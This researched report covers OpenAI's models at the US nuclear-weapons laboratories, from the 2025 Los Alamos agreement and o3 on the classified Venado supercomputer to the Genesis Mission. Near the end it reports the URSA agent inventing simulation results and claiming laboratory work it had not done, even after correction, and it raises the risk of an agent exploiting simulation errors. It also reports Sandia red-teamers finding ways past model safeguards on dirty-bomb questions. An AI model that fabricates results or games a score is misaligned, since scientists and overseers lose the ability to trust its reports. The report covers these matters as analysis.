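# OpenAI's models at the US nuclear-weapons laboratories

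## The January 2025 agreement and the laboratories it covers

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the machine. These three laboratories design, maintain and assess US nuclear weapons, though they also do much other science. OpenAI set out the terms in a short post, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) issued a press release the same day. Because much of the work is secret, the exact wording of these two texts matters more than it usually would in a press release.

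OpenAI announced the agreement at a Washington meeting that included its chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, which had taken office ten days earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, the company presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new administration.

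### The laboratories and stockpile stewardship

Two departments share responsibility for US nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that would deliver them. The Department of Energy looks after the warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) lists four NNSA missions: maintaining the stockpile, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, countering nuclear terrorism, and supplying reactors to the Navy. Weapons activities made up $19.9 billion of the NNSA's $25 billion budget request for fiscal year 2025.

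Contractors operate the NNSA's eight sites, which include the three laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive parts of warheads, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts.

For decades the laboratories checked their weapon designs by exploding them. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016) estimate in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* that the United States set off about one warhead a week in Nevada at the height of the Cold War. The 1,054th and last test, code-named Divider, took place on 23 September 1992. Spivey (2022) recounts in *Divider, 30 years later*, a Los Alamos magazine article, that it was not planned as the last but came just before a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton then extended.

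Warheads age, and since testing ended, engineers have sometimes had to replace old materials with substitutes that have never been through a nuclear explosion. In 1993 Clinton signed a directive that set the policy for stockpile stewardship, the programme for keeping existing weapons safe and working without test explosions. Experimenters study the materials and components separately, using imaging machines, lasers and "subcritical" experiments, which involve nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Physicists use the measurements to improve computer models of a whole weapon, which they run on supercomputers to predict how an ageing warhead would behave. Each year the directors of the three laboratories send the President and Congress their assessment of the stockpile. The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments under the moratorium by May 2024,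 according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

People inside the programme regard it as a success. As head of the NNSA, Hruby wrote in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider* (2022) that in many ways scientists understand the weapons better now than when they tested them. Bob Webster, then deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos, gave much of the credit to faster computers, but told Spivey that whether stewardship can succeed indefinitely "is not yet decided."

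The moratorium is also less firm than its age suggests. The 1992 law lifted its prohibition if a foreign state tested after September 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty that would ban all nuclear explosions, so the moratorium now rests only on presidential policy. President Trump has threatened since October 2025 to resume testing, but the US had not done so by the time of Daryl Kimball's remarks in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

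Neither January announcement puts an OpenAI model into nuclear command and control, a separate system run by the Defense Department. That system includes the radars and satellites that would detect an attack, the airborne command posts, and the links that would carry a President's order to bombers, submarines and missile silos. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that it comprises 250 individual systems. The government's 2022 review of nuclear policy committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out such a decision.

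### Reasoning models and their weights

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. It may break a problem into parts, try an approach, check the result and start again. The extra steps take more computing time and help most with mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024.

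A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without any connection to the company that trained it. Ordinary users of o1 never received its weights. They sent questions over the internet to a data centre, which sent back answers. That cannot work on a classified network, which the government keeps separate from the public internet. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos mentioned weights in January 2025, but a model can run on an isolated network only if a copy of its weights is there. The agreement therefore implied that OpenAI would hand over a copy, or at least place one on the laboratory's secure site.

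### The published terms

OpenAI described an agreement with "the U.S. National Laboratories", a group of seventeen, but the only concrete commitment concerned three of them. OpenAI would "work with Microsoft" to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that entered service in 2024 with about 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. The wording allowed OpenAI to supply a newer model, and later in 2025 Venado was running o3. OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure but did not explain what Microsoft would contribute to a machine that Los Alamos already owned.

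OpenAI listed six broad ways its models "will be utilized": basic science, the treatment of disease, energy technology, cybersecurity for the power grid, the early detection of biological and cyber threats, and the study of fundamental physics. Los Alamos printed the same six items, nearly word for word but in a different order, as examples of what "can be accomplished". The list looks like a set of shared hopes, since neither party attached a project, a budget or a date to any item.

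The two announcements differ much more on the sensitive points.

| Point | OpenAI | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Scientific research | National security research |
| Microsoft | Works with OpenAI on the deployment | No mention |
| Network | No mention | Venado will move to "a secure, classified network" |
| Nuclear work | A paragraph on nuclear security | No mention |
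| Review of uses | "Careful and selective review" | No mention |
| OpenAI staff with clearances | Will advise on AI safety | No mention |

OpenAI was supplying a model for classified use at the weapons laboratories, with nuclear work among the intended purposes, but this is clear only from reading OpenAI's post and the Los Alamos release together. OpenAI's post described Venado as built for materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics, and did not mention that it was about to move to classified use. The Los Alamos release disclosed the move but did not use the word "nuclear" in the body of its text.

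OpenAI's announcement gave 15,000 as the approximate number of scientists at all the national laboratories, then described Venado as a shared resource for researchers from three of them. The Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research* wrongly attributed to OpenAI the claim that up to 15,000 scientists would have access to Venado and the models on it. Neither party to the agreement estimated how many people would use the machine. The number must be smaller than 15,000, since most of the seventeen laboratories have no stated share in Venado and only people with clearance can use a classified network.

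Neither party published the contract with its announcement, or gave a price, a duration or the criteria for reviewing uses. They also did not say whether OpenAI would be able to see how researchers used the model once it was running. If it could not, it would have to rely on what the laboratories chose to tell it when reviewing those uses.

### The paragraph on nuclear security

OpenAI described nuclear work in three sentences, separately from its list of six uses. It wrote that the laboratories lead a nuclear security programme aimed at "reducing the risk of nuclear war" and keeping weapons and nuclear material safe around the world. It called this use "highly consequential" and thought it critical to support. The partnership would support this work with "careful and selective review of use cases" and AI safety consultations from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

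Of the NNSA's four missions, these aims sound most like the work against proliferation and nuclear terrorism. OpenAI did not mention maintaining the US stockpile, which takes most of the agency's money, but did not exclude it either. "Nuclear security" is a broad term in Washington, where the government calls the whole complex of weapons laboratories and warhead factories the Nuclear Security Enterprise. Supporters of deterrence would also say that a reliable arsenal reduces the risk of nuclear war. OpenAI's paragraph could therefore describe a narrow programme of guarding and detecting nuclear material, or one that also supports warhead research. The broader reading seems more likely, because the laboratories sharing the machine all work on the stockpile and Los Alamos described the purpose simply as national security research, but OpenAI's text does not settle it.

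OpenAI did not say whether its own staff, laboratory officials or both would conduct the promised review, whether they would examine a use before it began, or what would happen if they objected. It did promise consultation from its researchers with security clearances. Without clearances, they could not lawfully see the secret material that some of the questions would involve, but even with them, their advice could be overruled. People disagree about whether a review on these terms is adequate.

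### The earlier biology study

OpenAI said the agreement built on a "successful earlier collaboration" with Los Alamos that assessed whether advanced models could help someone create a bioweapon. That collaboration is a limited precedent because it was an open experiment with a safe laboratory task, and nobody involved had to decide which secret uses of a model to allow.

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the study in July 2024. OpenAI had already found that GPT-4 gave people "mild uplift", a small improvement in performance, on written tasks related to biological threats. Because describing a procedure is much easier than carrying it out, OpenAI (2024) planned to test both experts and novices in a working laboratory with help from GPT-4o, a model that could take in images and speech. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) described the aim as measuring how such models might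 lower the barrier for non-experts, although its summary of the design mentioned only experts.

The published study was more modest. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned five to have access to ChatGPT with the o1 model as well as the internet, and five to have the internet alone. Everyone had to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. On the first day, participants introduced a loop of DNA into the bacteria and left them to grow overnight. On the second, they picked a colony, grew it in broth and switched on production of the protein. On the third, they collected the cells to be tested for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer. Participants who failed could try once more after brief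 guidance from an expert.

Three of the five people in the ChatGPT group completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After second attempts, the totals rose to four and three. Mass spectrometry then confirmed that three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group had produced proinsulin.

These numbers are weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If it had made no difference, a random division of the ten participants would still have put at least three of the four first-time successes in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot without the statistical power to show an effect, and describe its results only as "consistent with" uplift. They also acknowledge that the task was too easy to separate the groups well, and that experts helped people who were stuck. Los Alamos National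 Laboratory was less careful in its own newsletter five months before the paper's date, writing in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

The observations of people at work are probably the more useful part. As OpenAI had planned, the team began with a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk, but volunteers found it distracting. It also kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix that, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

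The ten-person trial also appears to have come after the announcement that cited the collaboration as a success. Participants were encouraged to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which OpenAI released to the public in February 2025. Unless Los Alamos had early access to it, OpenAI must have been referring to the preparatory work.

A later trial used mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and again compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with AI had no statistically significant advantage in completing all the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, although it did better on 16 of the 17 steps.

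## Running o3 on a classified supercomputer

Almost seven months after the January agreement, Los Alamos announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado. By then OpenAI had delivered the model's weights and Los Alamos had moved the machine to a classified network, though the order is uncertain. The main facts come from press releases, and much of the detail comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 article by Joshua Keating, who had toured the laboratory that January. Vox discloses in the article that its parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

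### Venado's chips and speed

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Venado, which opened in April 2024, around two kinds of Nvidia chip. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, which each combine a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor, and 920 chips with only general-purpose processors (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Graphics processors do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. This suits physics simulations as well as language models, which multiply very large tables of numbers to produce each word. Venado could therefore run o3 on its existing chips.

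The laboratory had no comparable language model of its own. Aric Hagberg, who leads its computational sciences division, told Vox that on AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here."

Vox gives Venado's speed as around 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations per second, and its rank as 22nd in the world, but the rank is not based on that speed. On the TOP500 list, the standard ranking, Venado's score is 98.5 petaflops, or roughly a tenth of one exaflop. El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, which led the list in November 2025, scored about 1.8 exaflops.

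Operators get a TOP500 score by timing their machine as it solves an enormous set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Many physics simulations need that accuracy. Language models can use much less precise numbers, which the same chips process far faster. Nvidia rates a Grace Hopper chip at just under 4 petaflops for 8-bit arithmetic, on the generous assumption that it can skip half the multiplications because they involve a zero. For 2,560 chips, that comes to about 10 exaflops, so the larger figure is almost certainly a theoretical peak for AI work, and neither figure measures how quickly o3 answers a question.

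### The delivery of the weights and the move to a classified network

In May 2025, according to Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. OpenAI had released the model to the public the month before. It has never published o3's size, but even a trillion weights would fit on a drive or two small enough to hold in one hand. The guards were presumably there to prevent theft. The weights, though not a state secret, were some of OpenAI's most valuable property, since anyone who copied them could run o3 without paying the company or following its rules.

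The date of Venado's move to a classified network is less clear. In January, Los Alamos described the move as still to come. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), the laboratory's series about the machine's first year, described its new role "as it moves to a classified network" in the instalments of 8 and 15 May. In the second, Mark Chadwick, the associate director responsible for simulation and computing, said that "this move happened quickly". On 28 August the laboratory dated the move to "earlier this year", but Vox puts it in August.

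The laboratory's statements suggest that Venado moved to the classified network in the spring. Vox may have confused the date of the move with that of the August announcement, or the move may have happened in stages. Moving a supercomputer to another network mostly means disconnecting it, securing its storage and getting approval to process classified data on it, so Los Alamos could have started in May and begun classified work in August. This is a guess, but it would fit all the dates. If Vox is right about August, o3 could have spent up to three months on Venado before the machine was available for classified work.

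Los Alamos and the NNSA published almost identical announcements on 28 August, when OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, was visiting the laboratory. The Los Alamos announcement identified the model as o3, while NNSA (2025) referred only to OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models". The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said this was the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer like Venado. Both announcements listed the study of ageing plutonium and protection against biological threats among Venado's new tasks.

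The NNSA correctly described o3 as the latest of the o-series, but OpenAI had already launched a successor reasoning model, GPT-5, on 7 August.

### What running the model locally means

OpenAI can record the questions people send to ChatGPT over the internet. At the laboratory, a question goes from a researcher's desktop computer to the Venado supercomputer, which holds the model's weights in memory, calculates an answer and sends it back. Vox reports that the laboratory's computers are closed off from the wider internet, and that people use the model much as they would any chatbot.

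Several consequences follow from this arrangement, although neither OpenAI nor the laboratory spelled them out in their announcements:

- Questions and answers stay inside the classified network. OpenAI does not receive them in the ordinary course of use.
- The model does not update itself. To replace o3, someone would have to bring in a new set of weights, either by hand, as in May 2025, or through some other transfer that the laboratory's security officers had approved.
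- OpenAI cannot watch for misuse as it does on its own service, where it can scan conversations and close accounts. It would need the laboratory to share records, or to let OpenAI employees with security clearances inspect them on site.
- OpenAI cannot switch the model off remotely. It could refuse to supply newer versions, or rely on whatever rights its contract gives it.

In January 2025, OpenAI promised that researchers with clearances would advise on safety. This is the closest thing to a documented arrangement for monitoring, but it does not show that OpenAI can see records of what users type, since the researchers could advise without them.

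It is also unclear how closely the copy on Venado resembles the public o3. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse some requests about weapons, and screens conversations with separate software. A model that refused such requests would have limited use for a weapons designer. OpenAI may have changed the model's training for Los Alamos or left out the screening software, but neither party discussed this in its announcements.

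Vox writes that the chatbot "now has access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data". Researchers can give secret documents to a model on a classified network, but reading them does not change the model's weights. The laboratory or OpenAI would have to train the model further to build secret knowledge into it, and Los Alamos did not mention any such training in August. Some of the data is also unavailable to the model. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, showed Keating a library of magnetic tapes with nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network.

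### SandiaAI Chat

Staff at Sandia could use an OpenAI model before one ran on Venado. The laboratory opened SandiaAI Chat to its employees in May 2024, eight months before the agreement with OpenAI. It is a separate copy of ChatGPT in Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, and staff may use it for sensitive but unclassified questions. The system took 27 working days to build and six months to test, according to Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI chat*.

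| | SandiaAI Chat | o3 on Venado |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or announced | May 2024 | August 2025 |
| Location | Sandia's own area of Microsoft's cloud | A Los Alamos supercomputer |
| Permitted information | Unclassified, including some sensitive material | Classified |
| Users | Sandia staff | Researchers at all three weapons laboratories |
| Published number of users | More than 10,000 by early 2025 | None in the August 2025 announcement |

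Sandia's project manager, Mike Vigil, told Sandia Lab News that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI sees the questions or the answers. Questions put to the model on Venado stay inside the laboratory because the machine has no outside connection. Sandia's questions go to computers that Microsoft owns, so their privacy depends on how Microsoft has set up the service and on whether it keeps to the terms. Microsoft also limits how many questions Sandia can send at a time, and Sandia's programmers had to add tiny delays to stay below the limit.

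Sandia has disclosed more about misuse than Los Alamos did in its announcement. Sandia's security team tried to get round the model's safeguards, for example by asking how to build a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The team found a few methods that worked and reported them to Microsoft. Filters in the cloud service flag suspicious requests, which Sandia's computing staff check. By early 2025 they had found only false alarms. A laboratory can therefore review its own staff's use of a model without showing the questions to the developer. Los Alamos could do the same on Venado, but whether it does is not public.

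The 10,000 figure counts everyone who had tried SandiaAI Chat at least once, which at that point meant nearly every employee or contractor with their own computer. It does not measure regular use. Much of the use staff described was office work: writing code, tidying up emails and filling in the annual performance form, which caused traffic to jump the day before the deadline. Sandia National Laboratories later added a feature that lets people upload their own data for analysis.

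### Use of Venado since the installation

There is less evidence about demand on Venado. Grider told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Grider runs the laboratory's supercomputers and is well placed to know, but gave no figures in the article. The subheading of a 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory news item, "Los Alamos and OpenAI mark one year of partnership", reports "increased use of super intelligence models on Venado". In *Super Intelligence*, a page about its research programme, the laboratory uses the term for the field it used to call artificial intelligence. The term does not refer to a machine cleverer than any human.

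Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in August 2025 that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications". That figure covers the national laboratories in general and includes both science and national security work. Most of those applications were probably running on cloud services such as Sandia's, since the installation on Venado was new.

The move also cut off a number of scientific projects that were under way on Venado, according to Vox, which did not name them. The laboratory's articles about the first year describe some of the machine's earlier work. One team trained a model with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to predict how five materials break, including steel, shale and a type of high explosive. Another worked with a German research centre towards a single model that could describe any material. Los Alamos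 did not say whether either project was cut off. An open collaboration with foreign scientists would have been very hard to continue on a classified network, but the team studying fractures already ran most of its simulations on Chicoma, a different Los Alamos machine for open science.

Los Alamos had always planned to make Venado a classified machine, so its scientists were going to lose access to it eventually. Chadwick attributed the speed of the move to the pace of progress in AI.

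It is not publicly known which OpenAI model runs on Venado now. Los Alamos named o3 in August 2025, and Vox mentioned no replacement in April 2026. OpenAI has since released stronger models. As OpenAI described it, the agreement covered only the o-series, so GPT-5 or a later model might have required new terms as well as another delivery.

### Mission, Vision and other developers' models

Los Alamos plans two more supercomputers, partly because Venado is no longer available for open science. Mission will be used for classified weapons research and Vision for open research. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. They will run conventional simulations alongside AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

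The scientists who lost access may have a long wait for a new machine. In August 2025 Los Alamos expected one for basic science in 2026, and Vox wrote in April 2026 that this machine and a second new one would start that summer. But in July NNSA (2026) announced that only a first server would arrive over the summer, for testing, and that it expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Los Alamos National Laboratory has since reported that an Nvidia processor had arrived for early tests. Supercomputers at the laboratory now last about three to five years, according to Vox, so Venado may be near retirement by the time both new machines are fully in service. The NNSA did not say in its July announcement whether OpenAI's models would run on either of them.

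The weapons laboratories also use models from developers other than OpenAI. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore was making Claude available across the laboratory, to about 10,000 people. This was a version of Anthropic's commercial service for businesses, so it is more like SandiaAI Chat than the deployment on Venado.

There are signs that more developers will follow, though none proves that another company's model is already handling secret nuclear work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies contributing to a consortium for the Genesis Mission, the government programme to speed up research with AI. The contributions of AI tools and computing credits total $2.4 billion, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Contributing to the consortium does not by itself put a company's model at any of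 the three laboratories.

A second classified route opened in June 2026, when the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon, that is allowed to hold secret information about nuclear weapons. It will connect the agency's laboratories and factories and host its first projects under the Genesis Mission. Amazon's commercial cloud already offers models from several developers, so the new service could make it easier to use a model from an OpenAI competitor without installing it on a supercomputer. The NNSA did not name any AI model that would run there.

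## AI in stockpile and nuclear-security research

The weapons laboratories use "AI" for several kinds of software and often don't make clear in public statements which kind they mean. When an official credits AI with helping to maintain the stockpile, the work may not involve OpenAI.

### Simulations, specialised models and language models

Physics simulations are the oldest of the laboratories' main computing tools, and they are not AI. A simulation repeatedly applies physical equations to calculate how a material or device changes from one instant to the next. A detailed run can take hours or even days on some of the largest supercomputers, according to *URSA*, a Los Alamos paper (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025).

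The laboratories also train machine-learning models for narrow tasks, such as predicting how materials break, which a Los Alamos model does. One common type, an emulator, learns from many completed simulations to predict the results of new ones. It is much faster than the simulation but reliable only for cases similar to those it learned from.

A language model such as o3 works mainly with text and computer code. It is a poor substitute for a simulation, but it can write the simulation's input file, start the run, read the results and suggest what to try next. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes a system that combines language models, a physics simulation and an emulator to design fusion fuel capsules. One language-model agent edits the simulation's instructions and another sends the job to a supercomputer. The agents use quick predictions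 from the emulator, called Professor, to choose the next design.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has a similar project that pairs reasoning models from industry with scientific models developed in-house, according to the laboratory's *ArtIMis*.

### Maintaining old weapons and changing them

Plutonium ageing, one of the tasks that Los Alamos announced for Venado, is a typical problem in stockpile stewardship. Radioactive decay slowly damages plutonium's structure, so physicists want to know how long the metal in a warhead will behave as intended. Neither Los Alamos nor the NNSA explained in August 2025 what o3 would add. It could plausibly help with programming, planning simulations and searching old reports, with the simulations still producing the predictions.

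Gary Grider of Los Alamos told Vox that scientists can "take a weapon and give it the disease that we want" and then simulate its explosion with a thousand variations. Venado could run these physics simulations without a language model.

Vox also writes that data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests is now "training data" for AI. That may be true of some specialised models, but much of the archive was not ready for any model in early 2026. *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the U.S. Department of Energy's list of goals for the mission, states that much of the historical information existed only in undigitised notes, printed documents and photographs. The Department wants AI to read these records, reconstruct three-dimensional shapes from drawings, and link them to the results of past tests.

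AI could also help the laboratories change the weapons. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, asked Vox's reporter whether scientists could make a high explosive that would not go off if dropped, or one without toxic ingredients. Lang also suggested looking for components that are cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture. Lang did not say that any such project was under way.

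Such changes might make the weapons safer to handle. But each change makes a warhead less like the versions engineers tested before 1992, so the laboratories would have to rely more on simulation to show that it still works.

### The Genesis Mission's nuclear challenges

The clearest public account of what the government wants from AI in nuclear work comes from the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting the government's supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data in one platform. Vox puts the initial cost at $320 million.

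The Department of Energy published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission in February 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). Most concern civilian subjects such as fusion power, water supply and the electricity grid. Scoles (2026), in *Trump’s Genesis Mission is putting AI to work on nuclear weapons*, counts seven on nuclear weapons and national security. The count is eight if it includes a challenge on materials for "strategic deterrence", which the Department listed among the civilian ones.

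| Challenge | Proposed use of AI | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Historic nuclear data | Turn old records and drawings into data for simulations | Maintaining the arsenal |
| Experimental capacity | Plan, schedule and steer experiments | Maintaining the arsenal |
| Materials for deterrence | Develop and test materials, including ways to purify plutonium | Changing the arsenal |
| Design and production | Connect weapon designers and factories through shared digital models | Changing the arsenal |
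| Production and safety rules | Write safety analyses and work plans | Changing the arsenal |
| Emergency response | Combine radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports | Countering threats |
| Safeguarding nuclear materials | Search satellite images and other data for signs of weapons proliferation | Countering threats |
| Nuclear forensics | Trace material or debris to its origin | Countering threats |

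The categories in the last column overlap. Faster experiments, for example, would help with new designs as well as old weapons. None of the eight entries gives a budget, a deadline or the name of an AI developer.

The entries on production go well beyond maintaining existing warheads. The Department wants to deliver new weapons systems "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost" and promises "nothing short of a revolution in weapons design and production." It would have AI agents invent and test methods of purifying plutonium, then give scientists only the best options to review. It expects this to cut development time from months to days.

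Only the entry on safety rules mentions large language models by name. The models would read the regulations for hazardous facilities, automate safety analyses and write work plans, cutting the time for planning and documentation by more than half. They would also set up and run large numbers of simulations. Reading and drafting documents suits a model like o3 better than predicting the behaviour of plutonium, but mistakes could still be serious because workers' safety depends on these analyses. The Department asks for tests of the models' output, records of every step and expert oversight.

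The NNSA's emergency teams, which respond to nuclear and radiological incidents, currently review much of their data by hand. The Department of Energy hopes AI will cut the time between detection and response from days to hours. To catch attempts to divert or smuggle nuclear material, it wants models that search satellite images, sensor readings, public sources and government data for anomalies, then prepare evidence for a human analyst. In forensics, AI would examine images and measurements of a sample to work out how the material was processed and where it came from.

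The Department argues that faster forensics would deter attacks because an attacker could expect "decisive American retribution". If AI helped identify the source of a nuclear explosion, this defensive work could therefore influence a President's decision to retaliate. Letting a model launch weapons would be a very different matter, and Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, told Scoles that nobody in the government was proposing it. But a wrong answer given with high confidence could still be disastrous. In its forensics entry, the Department calls for uncertainty estimates and expert oversight but does not explain how these would work in a crisis.

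A later list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, expands the programme to 33 challenges from more than 15 agencies. One new challenge covers the design of "conventional and nuclear weapon components and full systems" and aims to cut development from years to months. Under the plan, AI would turn requirements into simulations, help plan tests and sort the results for experts, while "weapon professionals" would remain responsible for high-consequence technical judgements.

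### OpenAI's December 2025 memorandum

On 18 December 2025, less than a month after the executive order, OpenAI and the Department of Energy signed a memorandum of understanding to explore further work on AI and computing, including for the Genesis Mission. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for sharing information and technical expertise and for coordinating activities.

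According to OpenAI, the memorandum does not commit the company to provide any particular model, staff or computing power, or the Department to provide money or access to data. The two sides would settle such terms in follow-on agreements "as specific projects take shape". The only field OpenAI named as a possible area for collaboration was fusion energy.

The memorandum doesn't show whether OpenAI agreed to work on any of the nuclear challenges, which the Department published two months later. OpenAI's deployment on Venado was already running, and the company's post listed it as existing work. As in January, OpenAI did not mention the classified network. The word "nuclear" appears in the post only in the NNSA's full name.

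### The 1,000-scientist session

The largest public trial of these models at the laboratories was on 28 February 2025, before o3 reached Venado. Scientists at nine national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, spent the day trying reasoning models on problems from their own research. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025), participants used OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Nearly 50 people from Sandia joined the Los Alamos event.

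About 1,500 people took part in the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". They asked more than 4,000 research questions and entered more than 20,000 prompts, or about 13 prompts each, according to OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*. The topics included calculations for nuclear forensics. OpenAI published no figures for how many answers were correct, although it had said the event would lead to a follow-up report on the findings (*1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session*, 2025).

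The session collected examples more than it tested a hypothesis. Scientists chose their own problems, worked alone or in small groups, judged the answers and decided which records to share. There was no comparison group working without AI. Under the rules in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), laboratory leaders checked the shared records for sensitive information. The AI companies could then flag material for removal and use the rest to train their models. External publications could not link results to a particular model unless all participating companies agreed, which made independent comparisons of the models harder to publish.

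Many participants were impressed. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025), the chemist Nancy Washton said that working with AI let her do five times as much. At Los Alamos, the mathematician Russell Bent asked a model to summarise research on natural gas networks and then write code, and found that the code could go straight into an existing program. Kipton Barros, who works on theoretical physics there, found the models useful for learning about unfamiliar fields but worried about their reliability.

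At a smaller session at Argonne in November 2024, researchers brought scientific problems to OpenAI's o1-preview and recorded 180 conversations. *EAIRA* (2025) reports that 59% of respondents thought such models noticeably or significantly improved productivity, and 50% rated the solutions as strong or exceptional, but only 21% saw notable novelty. These are users' opinions, and the paper acknowledges that the survey did not identify which scientific skills the model was good or bad at.

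### A fusion experiment with the URSA agent

Bent was also among the Los Alamos researchers who developed URSA, an open-source set of AI agents for scientific research. The 2025 URSA paper is stronger evidence than the jam sessions because it includes an unclassified experiment with a measurable result and a baseline.

The agents had to design a small fuel capsule for a laser fusion experiment, choosing the thickness of its layers to maximize the neutrons it released in Helios, a simplified, one-dimensional physics simulation. The weapons laboratories study laser fusion for stockpile stewardship as well as for energy.

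Grosskopf and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini propose a design by playing three roles: one suggested an idea, one criticised it and one argued as a competitor. A second agent, running on o1, tested the proposal in Helios. The researchers then told it ten times to find a design with a higher yield. They repeated the experiment twice with the newer o4-mini and o3.

For comparison, they used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next design. One run started with 50 designs spread across the range of possibilities, and four others started with 10.

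URSA's first design in the main run produced no yield, but URSA found a nearly optimal design in fewer than 10 simulations. The best of the four shorter optimisation runs needed 47 simulations to do as well. The longer run needed 65 according to the paper, although the 50 initial and 18 additional simulations listed there add up to 68.

That saves a lot of time if each simulation takes days. However, URSA had a big advantage in the comparison. Its instructions included the full text of a published paper on designing similar capsules and a target yield that it should be able to reach, while the optimisation method started without this knowledge. Grosskopf and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning made the difference, but the paper it received may explain much of the result. They did not compare URSA with a physicist who had read the same paper, and nobody built the capsule for the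 experiment.

The researchers also published some failures. In one case, the software connecting URSA to Helios was broken. The agent reported that it could not run the simulation, then made up plausible results and claimed to have found the best design. In another, it claimed to have made and tested metal alloys in a laboratory, and kept claiming this after the researchers told it that it could not do so. Grosskopf and colleagues warn that someone who looks only at the final output could easily miss such fabrications. They recommend keeping logs that do not depend on the language model.

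It is unclear how far the results of the public experiments apply to classified weapons work. OpenAI's models could learn about fusion capsules from published research, but much of the equivalent knowledge about warheads is classified and was presumably missing from their training data. The experiments also do not test how well o3 uses the classified documents that researchers can give it on Venado.

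An agent's warhead design would also be harder to check than a fusion capsule design. Scientists can build a promising capsule and fire lasers at it, but under the current testing moratorium they cannot explode a new warhead. They would have to assess the design partly with the same simulations the agent used to find it. If a simulation contained an error, an agent searching for the best score might exploit it. The laboratories may have classified results on these problems, but outsiders cannot tell whether those results are encouraging.

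### Aires Tide

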